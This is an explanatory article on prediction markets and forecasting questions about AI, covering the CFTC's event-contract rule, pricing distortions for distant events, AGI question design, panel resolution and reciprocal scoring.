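US law lets the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) bar a contract from the exchanges it supervises if the contract involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity and the agency finds it contrary to the public interest (Skadden, *CFTC Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Prediction Markets*, 2026). In 2011 the CFTC wrote a rule that banned all five categories without defining them or requiring a finding about the public interest. Nearly every attempt to apply the rule led to a dispute, according to the law firm Cahill (2026).

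According to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), the CFTC proposed another blanket ban in May 2024, withdrew it in February 2026, proposed a case-by-case test in June and approved the final version on 4 December 2026. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication.

The CFTC's new rule bans no contracts automatically, but the agency expects to reject the overwhelming majority of those that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). Once an exchange lists a contract, the agency has 10 days to open a review and normally 90 days to finish it. If it issues no order by then, the contract can stay listed. The agency weighs the usefulness of the price against dangers such as manipulation and the misuse of confidential information. That last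 danger matters for contracts on AI company events, because laboratory staff know release dates before anyone else.

AI isn't one of the five categories, but many AI disasters would fall under them. The CFTC's June proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), classes a contract as involving terrorism if it pays out when a state-sponsored cyberattack shuts down electricity transmission in New York for more than a day. Stealing a model from a laboratory would fall under the unlawful activity category.

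Under the CFTC's proposal, even a contract on whether Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro is out of office by a certain date involves assassination, because an assassination is one way for it to pay. The exchange would have to rewrite it to pay only for other causes, such as an electoral defeat or a resignation. If the CFTC applies the final rule in the same way, a contract on whether AI will cause a thousand deaths by 2030 would have to exclude deaths caused by terrorists with an AI-designed pathogen or by autonomous weapons in a war. It would then mostly cover accidents, and its price would leave out much of what people fear from AI.

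The proposal does allow contracts on how governments and markets react. It doesn't treat a contract on stricter airport screening as involving terrorism, or one on the price of oil as involving war. An exchange could therefore list a contract on whether a government will restrict AI models that give biological advice, but the price would combine the chance of a disaster with the chance of a political response. A direct question about harm has to be asked on a platform without betting, such as Metaculus, or put to an expert panel.

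### Why prices of distant events mislead

Suppose a contract has a 95% chance of paying $1 in four years. If money earns 4% a year elsewhere, the contract is worth only about 81 cents today (0.95/1.04⁴), because 81 cents invested elsewhere would grow to 95 cents in that time. Someone who reads the price as a probability would put the chance of payment at 81% instead of 95%.

The price of an unlikely event can also be too high. Betting against an event costs $1 minus the contract's price, and that money is tied up for four years. A trader who thinks an event is 3% likely will pay at most 2.6 cents to bet on it and at most 83 cents to bet against it. At any price between 2.6 and 17 cents, this trader does better by leaving the money in the bank.

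The table shows the prices at which a trader who doesn't mind risk has no reason to bet either way, if money earns 4% elsewhere and the exchange pays no interest.

| Years until settlement | Trader who believes 3% | Trader who believes 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 to 6.7 cents | 91 to 95 cents |
| 4 | 2.6 to 17 cents | 81 to 96 cents |
| 10 | 2.0 to 34 cents | 64 to 97 cents |

A few enthusiastic buyers could therefore keep the price of a ten-year contract on an AI disaster at 30 cents, even if everyone else thought the chance was 3%, because nobody would profit enough from correcting it.

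Exchanges can close this gap by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi began doing so in 2024, and Polymarket began similar payments on some long-dated markets in 2025. Rates and eligible markets change, so converting the price of a long-dated contract into a probability requires checking the current terms.

Interest doesn't solve every problem with distant questions. Sempere points out that a bet on whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth favours "no", because a winning "yes" bet pays out when money matters least. A bet on human extinction has a similar problem, because nobody would be alive to collect on a winning "yes" bet.

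Questions about distant events also make it hard to tell who forecasts well. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. It would take 50 years to arrive on average, and until then a forecaster who says 0% would have a better record than one who correctly says 2%. This problem affects Metaculus as much as the exchanges. Light trading is an added problem for long questions in particular. In Asterisk's analysis, higher volume was associated with greater accuracy among markets that lasted at least 90 days, but not significantly among shorter ones.

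### What the markets are good for

The strongest defence of today's markets is that they track risks well. Asterisk counts 2,821 markets of this kind, with a median of $82,000 traded. Of these, 199 cover armed conflicts and settle daily or weekly, so readers can see from their prices, almost in real time, whether a conflict is escalating. In June 2025 many Middle East experts dismissed the possibility of an American strike on Iran's nuclear programme, while the markets gave a 58% chance of strikes that week, when American bombers were already on their way. One case proves little about accuracy, but it shows that a price can be a useful check on expert opinion.

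Questions are also easy to open. PolymarketScan's *All Polymarket Markets* counted 17,553 active markets on Polymarket in June 2026. Since Asterisk found no significant link between volume and accuracy in short markets, somebody interested in AI could reasonably open many small, short questions instead of trying to attract many traders to a few. But very small markets can be badly wrong. Kalshi's weekly COVID markets, which started in 2021, averaged $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant struck, one of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would rise to a level that they then reached.

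Conflicts are the largest group of risk markets, so the CFTC's rule threatens the most successful use of prediction markets on American exchanges. AI risks are also a harder subject for markets. Asterisk finds that markets monitor dangers already in the news but don't detect new ones, because too few people bet on a story until it is big. The first signs of a dangerous AI capability might appear in an obscure technical report that few traders would read.

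Critics complain that the supply of questions follows what people like to bet on rather than what anyone needs to know. About 90% of Kalshi's trading is on sports. Asterisk classed 6,797 of the roughly 194,000 markets on the two exchanges as potentially useful. Optimists hope that gamblers will eventually move on to serious questions, as Google's first internal prediction market did use entertaining questions to attract employees, but this hasn't happened so far on the public exchanges. Trading in the potentially useful markets peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 election and was about $466 million a month in early 2026. The accuracy of these markets stopped improving in early 2025.

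Bettors are only part of the problem. Kalshi ran COVID markets on the questions experts had wanted asked, but no hospital system or health agency seems to have used the answers. Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, with little effect on institutions. If nobody has a use for the answers, better questions won't help much. Someone designing AI questions would therefore do well to ask a person with a decision to make, such as an official drafting a safety rule, which forecasts could change that decision.

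## Turning an AI outcome into a question that can be settled

An official drafting a safety rule may want to know when AI will be able to do the work of an ordinary office employee. That outcome is too vague for any platform to score. Operationalization turns it into a question with resolution criteria, and a small change of wording can move the answer by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task better or more cheaply than people by 2047, but only a 20% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2079. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports both figures. Its author could not see why they were so far apart, since an occupation is just a bundle of tasks.

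### From an outcome to a rule

The question writer first names the outcome and the decision that depends on it in a plain sentence. The writer then lists several measures that could stand in for the outcome and looks for cases in which each would give the wrong answer. The table does this for office work. Murphy and colleagues asked the LEAP experts about versions of the two measures in the middle rows.

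| Possible measure | It could wrongly settle yes if | It could wrongly settle no if |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on a test of office tasks | the tasks are short and real jobs involve long projects | the test includes skills the job doesn't need |
| Share of work hours in which people use AI | people use AI all day but employers still need them | AI replaces workers entirely, and their hours drop out of the survey |
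| Number of jobs in chosen office occupations | a recession cuts the jobs | firms keep staff whom AI could replace |
| A company's announcement that AI has replaced a department | the company exaggerates to impress investors | companies that do this keep quiet |

Sempere points out another trap, which is that companies often change the work instead of automating a job as it is. A restaurant can design its menu around what machines cook well, and portable music players changed how people hear music without automating concert halls. A question about "leading labs" that lists today's leaders will miss newcomers. Sempere's forecasting group instead counted any laboratory that had, in the past two years, done a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest one at the time. That definition can include newcomers, but it works only while somebody keeps good records of the largest training runs.

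The next step is to fix a source and a date. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) prints the instructions that the company FutureSearch gives to language models for drafting forecasting questions. These instructions are also a good checklist for people. Under them, a question fails if a key term is undefined or if its source may not exist on the settlement date. Their example of a bad question is whether global investment in AI will pass $150 billion "according to a report published by Gartner, McKinsey, or similar". Those firms may publish no report, or one that lacks that number or comes out too late.

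Relying on a regular publication avoids the problem but has drawbacks. LEAP's question about private investment in AI uses an annual series, which the median expert expected to rise from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030. But the series covers only certain private-equity deals. It may leave out research spending by publicly traded companies, government funding and the cost of data centres, so $260 billion could be far from the world's total spending on AI. Sources also revise their figures. LEAP told its panel that generative AI assisted about 2% of US work hours, and a later version of the same study implied about 4%. The rules therefore need to state which edition counts.

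FutureSearch's other instructions address smaller problems. A question should have a start date, an end date and a time zone, and it should avoid phrases such as "the next model". A stranger should be able to find the answer in about ten minutes. When an outcome is hard to define, the question can ask about a specific part of it instead. For example, a question about war between China and Taiwan could ask whether either side fires more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, because "missile" is much easier to define than "war".

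Under one of these instructions, the models should set numerical thresholds so that a sensible forecast lands between 5% and 95%, and ideally between 30% and 70%. This suits FutureSearch better than it would suit the official. It makes sense for a contest meant to separate good forecasters from bad ones, since everybody scores well on near-certainties, but applied to AI risk it would exclude most questions about catastrophes.

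The last step is to test the draft question on people who did not write it. They can read the rules, imagine several ways events might turn out, and say how they would settle each one. If they disagree, the wording needs more work. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, says in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that an ill-defined question can produce "100 people forecasting 100 different questions". LEAP asked how much class time American schoolchildren would spend with AI tutors, but so many panelists misread the question that the researchers left it out of their analysis.

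### Rigour and relevance

Each of these steps makes a question easier to settle, but many of them also move it further from what the official wanted to know. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this the trade-off between rigour and relevance. A rigorous question has an answer that everybody will accept, preferably soon, while a relevant one bears directly on the decision. It is rigorous to ask whether AI will score above 80% on a test of office tasks by next December, but the official might learn little from the answer. It is relevant to ask whether AI will have taken over most office work by 2040, but the answer will come too late to help.

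One proposal is to use a portfolio of questions rather than look for a single one that is both relevant and easy to settle. Some would be certain to settle but of doubtful relevance, and others would be plainly relevant but hard to settle. The first kind would come in clusters of early warning signs, each linked to the distant outcome in its own way. On the second kind, forecasters would be scored on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements, a method related to panel resolution.

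The link between the early signs and the outcome is the weak point. Karger and colleagues admit that nobody has an objective way to check whether experts choose these signs well, or knows how quickly the signs lose predictive power as the outcome gets further away. A question writer can specify exactly how a question about an early sign will be settled and still have only a hunch that the sign matters.

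### AGI as a list of tests

The best-known attempt to define AGI in testable terms is a pair of Metaculus questions. In each, forecasters predict when a single AI system that can pass a set of four tests will be built and publicly announced. Both sets include a Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
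|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for chatbots | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask the machine |
| Knowledge and language | Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a question set covering dozens of academic subjects, with at least 75% in each |
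| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, using suitable robot parts |

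The median dates on Metaculus, September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI, have wide ranges around them. In late October 2026, the middle half of the forecasters' probability ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI.

The early end of the range for weakly general AI, 23 September 2026, had already passed while the question was still open. Some forecasters may not have updated old forecasts, and others may think that an existing system could pass but that nobody has demonstrated it. Some of the criteria would make a demonstration awkward, because the Loebner contest has stopped running and a model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams. The resolution date therefore probably depends partly on when somebody runs the tests and how literally Metaculus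 reads its rules.

The median for general AI is 38 months later than the median for weakly general AI, so forecasters expect the general list to take longer. Given what AI can now do in mathematics and programming, the delay is more likely to come from the model car or the tougher conversation test than from the written exams. The 38 months is not a forecast of the time between weakly general AI and general AI, because medians can't be subtracted like single dates. Despite the names, neither list contains the other, and a system could qualify as general without ever having played *Montezuma's Revenge*.

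Critics call the general list both too strict and too loose. It is too strict, according to 80,000 Hours, because robotics lags behind other AI skills, and a system could do remote office jobs or help with research without being able to build a model car. It is also too loose, because none of the tests involves carrying out a long project or having a new scientific idea, so a system might pass all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Both objections can be right, so for the official, the general AI date could come too late as a warning about some kinds of office work and too early for others.

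The main argument for such a list is that it stays the same, so forecasts can be compared between groups and over time. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048 under the same definition. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave it a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. By October, the date for a 50% chance had moved forward to November 2030. Since the criteria did not change, the movement reflects changes in opinion or in who was forecasting, not in the meaning of "AGI".

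On Manifold, a user called RemNi opened more than twenty AGI markets with the same criteria and different deadlines. One of them, *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, had 341 traders by November 2025. RemNi described AGI as a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, and mentioned abilities such as planning and learning quickly from experience, but didn't specify a test. RemNi then deleted the account, leaving nobody who could explain the definition.

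A moderator proposed copying Manifold's main AGI market, which relies on a demanding Turing test. Several traders refused. One had bet on "no" because a Turing test seemed a poor criterion. Another argued that a test of whether an AI can pass for human would settle a year or two late, because the leading laboratories train their models not to deceive people. The moderator also suggested the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could take over a remote employee's job. A trader answered that such a system might do the job without learning quickly from experience, which RemNi's description required. Annulling the market would have ended the argument, but someone objected that it would take back profits traders had made years earlier. The moderator had bet heavily on "no" and admitted this was a conflict of interest.

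The choice of definition hardly mattered for the 2026 deadline because the price was at 1.1%, but it could decide how the markets for 2030 or 2040 resolve. Until somebody settles the definition, the prices in those markets combine the chance that AI reaches a certain level with the chance that a moderator will accept that level as AGI.

### How questions go out of date

Even a carefully worded question can go wrong after it opens, and AI questions do so quickly. The simplest problem is with the source used to settle the question. A market on which company has the "top AI model" needs to name a leaderboard, because Arena and LiveBench can put different companies first. Naming the source isn't always enough. When Bosse and colleagues had a person check 100 of their questions, three deserved annulment because the data were unavailable. For two of them, the sources that the rules allowed did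 not publish the figure. For the third, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. It helps to write a fallback in advance. Most of LEAP's factual questions name a source and say how many outside experts will settle the question if that source fails.

A benchmark can also *saturate*, when scores get so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish one system from another. Metaculus asks for the highest score before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that test abstract reasoning. In late October 2026 the median forecast was 96.5, with the middle half of the probability between 94.4 and 98.3. The forecast may well be accurate, but the answer will reveal little about progress, because AI could improve greatly over the next year without the score moving more than three points.

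Saturation does more harm when a question compares two scores. Murphy and colleagues asked their panel how the best openly downloadable models would compare with the best closed ones on several benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-2. Once both kinds of model score close to 100%, the gap between their scores nearly disappears, even if the closed models are far more capable. A policymaker could then conclude that open models had caught up, when the test was too easy to show the difference.

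LEAP planned for saturation on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems on which the best model scored 19% in April 2025. It defines saturation as a score above 90%. If nobody has published scores in the year before settlement because the benchmark has saturated, the institute will settle the question with the help of at least three experts. If the benchmark changes, the institute will also try to have models run on the original problems. These rules allow the question to be settled, but they can't make a score of 97% informative. Open-ended quantities, such as the length of the projects AI can finish or the cost of a given result, don't have this ceiling.

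An event can also happen sooner than the question writer imagined. In 2025, LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave a chance of about 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had settled one of the problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids (Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of another of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. A week before, forecasters had expected that proof around 2035, according to a comment by the AI theorist Eliezer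 Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

The LEAP question will probably still settle "no" for 2027. A "yes" requires credible reports by the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution. The institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians before it will consider a solution. The institute decides at its sole discretion whether a solution has won that acceptance (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022). The two years can't run out before late 2028, whichever proof counts.

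Mayland noticed the two-year rule when he forecast the question in 2025, and gave only 2% for 2027, against 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He also pointed out that in the one earlier case, the Poincaré conjecture, seven years passed between publication and Clay's announcement that the solution met the conditions. At that pace, the answer for 2030 would also be "no". The median expert's 20% for 2030 is therefore hard to interpret, because it combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about how quickly a committee will recognize a solution, and it is unknown how many panelists had read Clay's rules.

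On a more literal reading, the two-year wait doesn't apply, because LEAP's rules mention reports that a solution "has been found" and don't say that Clay must award the prize. This may matter because OpenAI does not intend to claim the money, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the Riemann announcement a moment of enormous historic significance. But it did not declare the problem solved, and it expected an "arduous" journey to human understanding of the proof. On either reading, the question still seems to need a clearer statement before it can be settled.

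If that statement is made, five mathematicians must also decide, by majority, whether the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without the AI. That may not be easy for the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz mentions that the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo is working on a separate 940-page attempt, which Masullo himself says has problems and is far from ready.

Other questions about the same event were worse. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI working on its own and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. The median date among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The scale begins in January 2030, so a forecaster who expected a proof in 2026 could only say "before 2030". Another Metaculus question, by the user isinlor (2020), was about whether AI would solve the next Millennium problem,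 and its forecast stood at 38% in November 2025. These questions all concerned AI and the same few problems, but a reader would have to study the rules to see why the forecasts couldn't be compared.

LEAP could have avoided most of this by asking two questions. The first could ask when a program that checks proofs line by line will accept a proof of one of the problems, provided mathematicians confirm that the formal statement matches the original. The second could ask when Clay will recognise a solution. Mowshowitz reports that the community behind Lean, a proof-checking program, has verified the Riemann proof, so the first question would have settled "yes" within days of the announcement.

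### Writing and settling questions automatically

All this checking takes time, which limits how many questions people can write. FutureSearch handed much of the job to language models. In autumn 2025, its system started with 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for large American companies. A model with web access proposed up to seven rough questions for each text, and another gave each question precise resolution criteria, which produced 14,073 drafts. Other models rated every draft for quality, ambiguity and how easily a model could settle it. Only drafts with top marks on all three were kept, and removing duplicates left 1,499, about one in nine.

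From the 100 questions checked by hand, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the whole set needed annulment, though with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from 1.1% to 8.4%. The historical rate on Metaculus is about 8%. This comparison somewhat favors FutureSearch's system, because its questions all settled within about three months, while many on Metaculus stay open for years, which gives sources more time to disappear. In a separate test, outside forecasters accepted about 75% of a sample of 149 questions, and called 17% trivial or uninteresting and 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

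The system also settled the questions, using three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a fourth model to break ties. It got about 95% right. Two of the four mistakes in the hand-checked sample were wrong answers, and the other two were questions it should have annulled. Across the whole set it annulled only five questions, or 0.3%. So the system is more likely to give a bad question a confident answer, which then counts towards somebody's score, than to annul it. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

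The models struggled most to establish that something obscure had *not* happened, for example, that the US Treasury had not added five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. A search that finds nothing proves little if newspapers would have ignored the event. Many AI questions have this problem. If a question asks whether any laboratory will lose control of a model during internal testing, a lack of reports could mean that nothing happened or that a laboratory lost control and told nobody.

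The system's question topics depend on the news it starts from. Regulatory and policy actions made up 22.5% of the questions, followed by US government policy, the economy and international security. There were categories for sports and politics and for hurricanes, but none for AI. Bosse and colleagues suggest AI development as a subject for later work. Their pipeline could produce AI questions from technical reports and laboratory announcements, but it would still favour outcomes that settle soon and leave a public record, so it is better suited to supplying a portfolio's rigorous questions than its relevant ones.

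### Combining several imperfect measures

When no single measure captures the outcome, a question writer can ask about several and combine the answers into an index. Sempere credits the idea to *Future Indices*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. The official could ask about a benchmark of office tasks, the share of work hours that involve AI, and employment in certain occupations. A flaw in one measure would then distort the index less, because the others would not all have the same flaw.

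The forecasts need a common scale before anyone can average them. One way is to express each as a share of the distance from today's value to a value the official would consider alarming. If AI assists 5% of work hours now and 45% would be alarming, a forecast of 25% counts as 0.5. Karger and colleagues describe early warning signs that experts chose for high correlation with the outcome and low correlation with one another. The same principle works for weighting the forecasts, so a measure deserves more weight if it tracks the outcome closely and less if it repeats other measures.

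Suppose two programming benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome and 0.9 with each other. A survey of work hours has a correlation of only 0.5 with the outcome, but just 0.2 with each benchmark. The best weights are those for which, measure by measure, the weights multiplied by that measure's correlations with every measure (1 with itself) add up to its correlation with the outcome. If each benchmark gets weight a and the survey gets b, that means:

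- for each benchmark, a + 0.9a + 0.2b = 0.6;
- for the survey, 0.2a + 0.2a + b = 0.5.

The solution is a = 0.27 and b = 0.39, which gives each benchmark about 29% of the total weight and the survey about 42%. The survey gets the most weight even though it is the poorest guide by itself.

The choice of measures matters much more than the weights. In this example, the index with the best weights and the one with equal weights both have a correlation of 0.72 with the outcome, to two decimal places, while an index of the two benchmarks alone reaches only 0.62. It is reassuring that equal weights do so well, because nobody has the data to estimate these correlations for something like AGI, and any precise weights would be guesses. Equal weights and a varied set of measures are a sensible default. Statisticians can go further and treat the measures as signs of a single latent variable.

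If three yes/no questions in an index each stand at 30%, forecasters expect 30% of them to settle "yes" on average. The index doesn't show how likely all three are to settle "yes" together, since that depends on how the events are linked. The index's designer should also decide in advance what happens when a benchmark saturates or a source disappears, for example that the remaining measures share its weight. Otherwise the index may jump for reasons unrelated to AI.

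Sempere notes that bundles of similar questions take more work to write and can be dull to forecast. He also doubts that they work for every concept. People disagree about what would count as "disempowering humanity", for example, and adding more measures doesn't settle that disagreement.

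## Asking about outcomes that no one can settle

Some questions can't be settled, or can't be settled in time to be useful, however carefully they are worded. If humans go extinct, nobody will be left to settle a bet on it, and a question about 2060 will settle too late to help an official drafting a safety rule now. People who agree on every fact about AI in 2030 may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. For such questions, researchers have proposed paying forecasters to predict other people's judgements instead of the outcome.

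### Why a bet on extinction can't pay

Suppose an exchange lists a contract that pays $1 if humans go extinct by 2050, and it trades at 10 cents. The table shows what each side would gain or lose, ignoring interest.

| | Humans survive | Humans go extinct |
|---|---|---|
| Buy "yes" for 10 cents | Lose 10 cents | Win 90 cents, with nobody left to spend them |
| Buy "no" for 90 cents | Win 10 cents | Lose 90 cents, with nobody left to miss them |

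Money is worth something only if humanity survives, and then anyone who bet on extinction loses. If "yes" trades at 10 cents, even someone who thinks extinction is 60% likely has no reason to buy it, and can make 10 cents by buying "no" at 90. The price should therefore fall towards zero whatever traders believe. Someone might still buy "yes" at 10 cents in the hope of selling at 15 after a frightening year, but they would be forecasting other traders' opinions.

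Scoring rules have the same flaw. Suppose a forecaster believes extinction has probability q and reports r. If humans survive, the Brier score is r², and if they don't, no score matters, so the best report is zero for every q. Lehmann's *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a similar case in business. A manager asks for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy when the quarter ends. The respondent's best answer is zero, because the firm won't pay if it goes bankrupt.

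Smaller disasters distort forecasts less. If a forecaster believes a catastrophe has probability q, and a reward would be worth only a fraction w as much after it, the best report under the Brier score is qw / (qw + 1 − q). A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% would report 5.3% if the catastrophe halved the reward's value, and 1.1% if it cut the value by 90%.

Distant dates are a milder problem than extinction. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when there is only some chance that anyone will check the answer, because that chance scales every expected score equally. The organisation that promised to score a forecast about 2060 may have closed by then, but forecasters still do best by being honest as long as closure is equally likely whatever the answer turns out to be. However, few people will work hard for a reward so far away. With extinction,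 whether anyone checks depends on the answer, so the incentive to be honest disappears too.

### Letting a panel decide

Panel resolution settles a question by a vote when no one can establish the outcome. The question writer names a group of people, a date, and the options they will choose from. Forecasters predict the vote, the group votes on that date, and a scoring rule compares the forecasts with the result. Forecasters who can't sway the vote do best by honestly reporting what they expect. But the panel isn't rewarded for voting honestly, and a forecast of the vote is not the same as a forecast of the event.

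LEAP used this method in a 2025 survey that described three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid one, it writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes every human software engineer. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the general level of AI progress. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, and Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance that progress would be rapid.

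Critics noticed that forecasting a panel's answer differs from forecasting the outcome itself, and one of them showed how much this could matter. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert also thinks "rapid" has a 90% chance of being the panel's most common answer if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. More than two-fifths of that comes from cases in which the panel is wrong.

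LEAP asked for a share of the panel rather than a probability. The critic imagined a panel of 57, of whom 49 would say "rapid" if progress were rapid and 13 would say so if it weren't. For an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, the best answer under LEAP's squared-error rule is the average, 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3 panelists, or 37% of the panel. If forecasts were scored by their absolute distance from the result, the best answer would be the median, which is 13 panelists, or 23% of the panel, and matches the expert's belief only by coincidence. (The critic's figures, 20 and 11 panelists, are slightly too low.)

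| What the survey could ask | Best answer from an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely |
|---|---|
| How likely is it that progress will be rapid? | 23% |
| How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will say "rapid"? | 37% |

We can also calculate a forecaster's belief from their answer about the panel. If the panel chooses "rapid" with probability h when that is right and f when it is wrong, a forecaster who gives rapid progress a probability of q should expect the panel to choose "rapid" with probability f + (h − f)q. An answer of 23% therefore implies a belief of 23% if the panel never errs, 16% if h is 90% and f is 10%, and only 4% if h is 90% and f is 20%. A forecaster who accepts the last pair of rates should not answer below 20%, however unlikely they think rapid progress is.

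Panel errors matter even more for unlikely events. If a panel would wrongly declare an AI disaster 2% of the time, a forecaster who puts the true chance at 0.1% and one who puts it at 0.01% should both answer about 2%. Panel resolution is therefore a poor way to measure small risks unless the panel almost never raises false alarms.

It is also unclear which question the experts answered. The description of the scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread what he was being asked. Respondents also couldn't reject all three scenarios, so a vote for "rapid" would mean only that it was the closest of the three to what the respondent expected.

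The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended asking experts to predict a panel's vote. They argued that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so nobody could check the accuracy of experts' answers to a direct question about progress. They also argued that predicting the vote separates an expert's own view from what the expert thinks colleagues will conclude, so someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still forecast everyone else's vote well.

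When a panel decides how a question resolves, a reader can't tell from a forecast alone whether it reflects the forecaster's view of AI progress or of how the panel will vote. One person might answer 50% because they think rapid progress is as likely as not and expect the panel to recognise it. Another might answer 50% because they expect panelists to vote more or less at random.

The critic proposed asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then for the panel's most common answer, and then for the share of the panel that would agree with the expert if progress were rapid. Only the last two could be scored. The institute wants to avoid making a long survey longer, but at least the first two questions seem worth the space. The first would tell readers what experts believe, and a large, unexplained gap between the answers to the first and second would suggest that people had misread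 one of them.

### Predicting another group's forecast

If a panel votes on the answer in 2030, forecasters still have to wait years for a result. With *reciprocal scoring*, the organiser can score forecasts as soon as everyone has answered. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks both the same question. Each person's prize depends on the squared distance between their forecast and the other group's median. The organiser can pay prizes immediately, so even forecasters who expect extinction can receive them.

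Reciprocal scoring elicits what people expect other careful forecasters to say. Those answers will match their own beliefs only if the organiser rules out easier ways of agreeing. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, because anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize.

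Now suppose Anna always does the serious work, and Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the game does. Suppose everyone believes that all who do the work will reach the same answer. If the prize is large enough to justify the effort, the only equilibrium left is for everyone to do the work and report the result.

The weak point is the belief that careful people will agree. Suppose internal test results lead an employee of an AI laboratory to put the chance of some disaster at 20%, but the employee expects the other group's median to be 5%. The prize rewards an answer of 5%. In a second model, forecasters also care about the truth, and submit a weighted average of their own estimate and the answer they expect from others. An employee who gave both equal weight would submit 12.5%. A larger prize, meant to make people work harder, would also pull the answer closer to 5%.

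Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for an article in an obscure language but not for a laboratory's secret, which nobody outside the laboratory has a 10% chance of finding.

Forecasters might also put in little effort, collude with a friend in the other group, or shade their answers because they think the others are biased. Collusion is a danger in schemes that pay people for agreeing. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014) in which online workers repeatedly earned money for matching one another's reports. They soon settled on false reports that paid more, while workers on a flat wage reported more truthfully. The experiment was a harsh test, because cheating was unusually easy and telling the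 truth took no work.

### What the experiments found

The main experiment on reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues ran in June 2021, gave better results. They analysed forecasts by 1,284 people on ten questions about topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The questions settled at the end of that month. One group competed for prizes based on the Brier score, and another for prizes based on how close they came to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. A control group was told that accuracy didn't matter, and its prizes went to people drawn at random.

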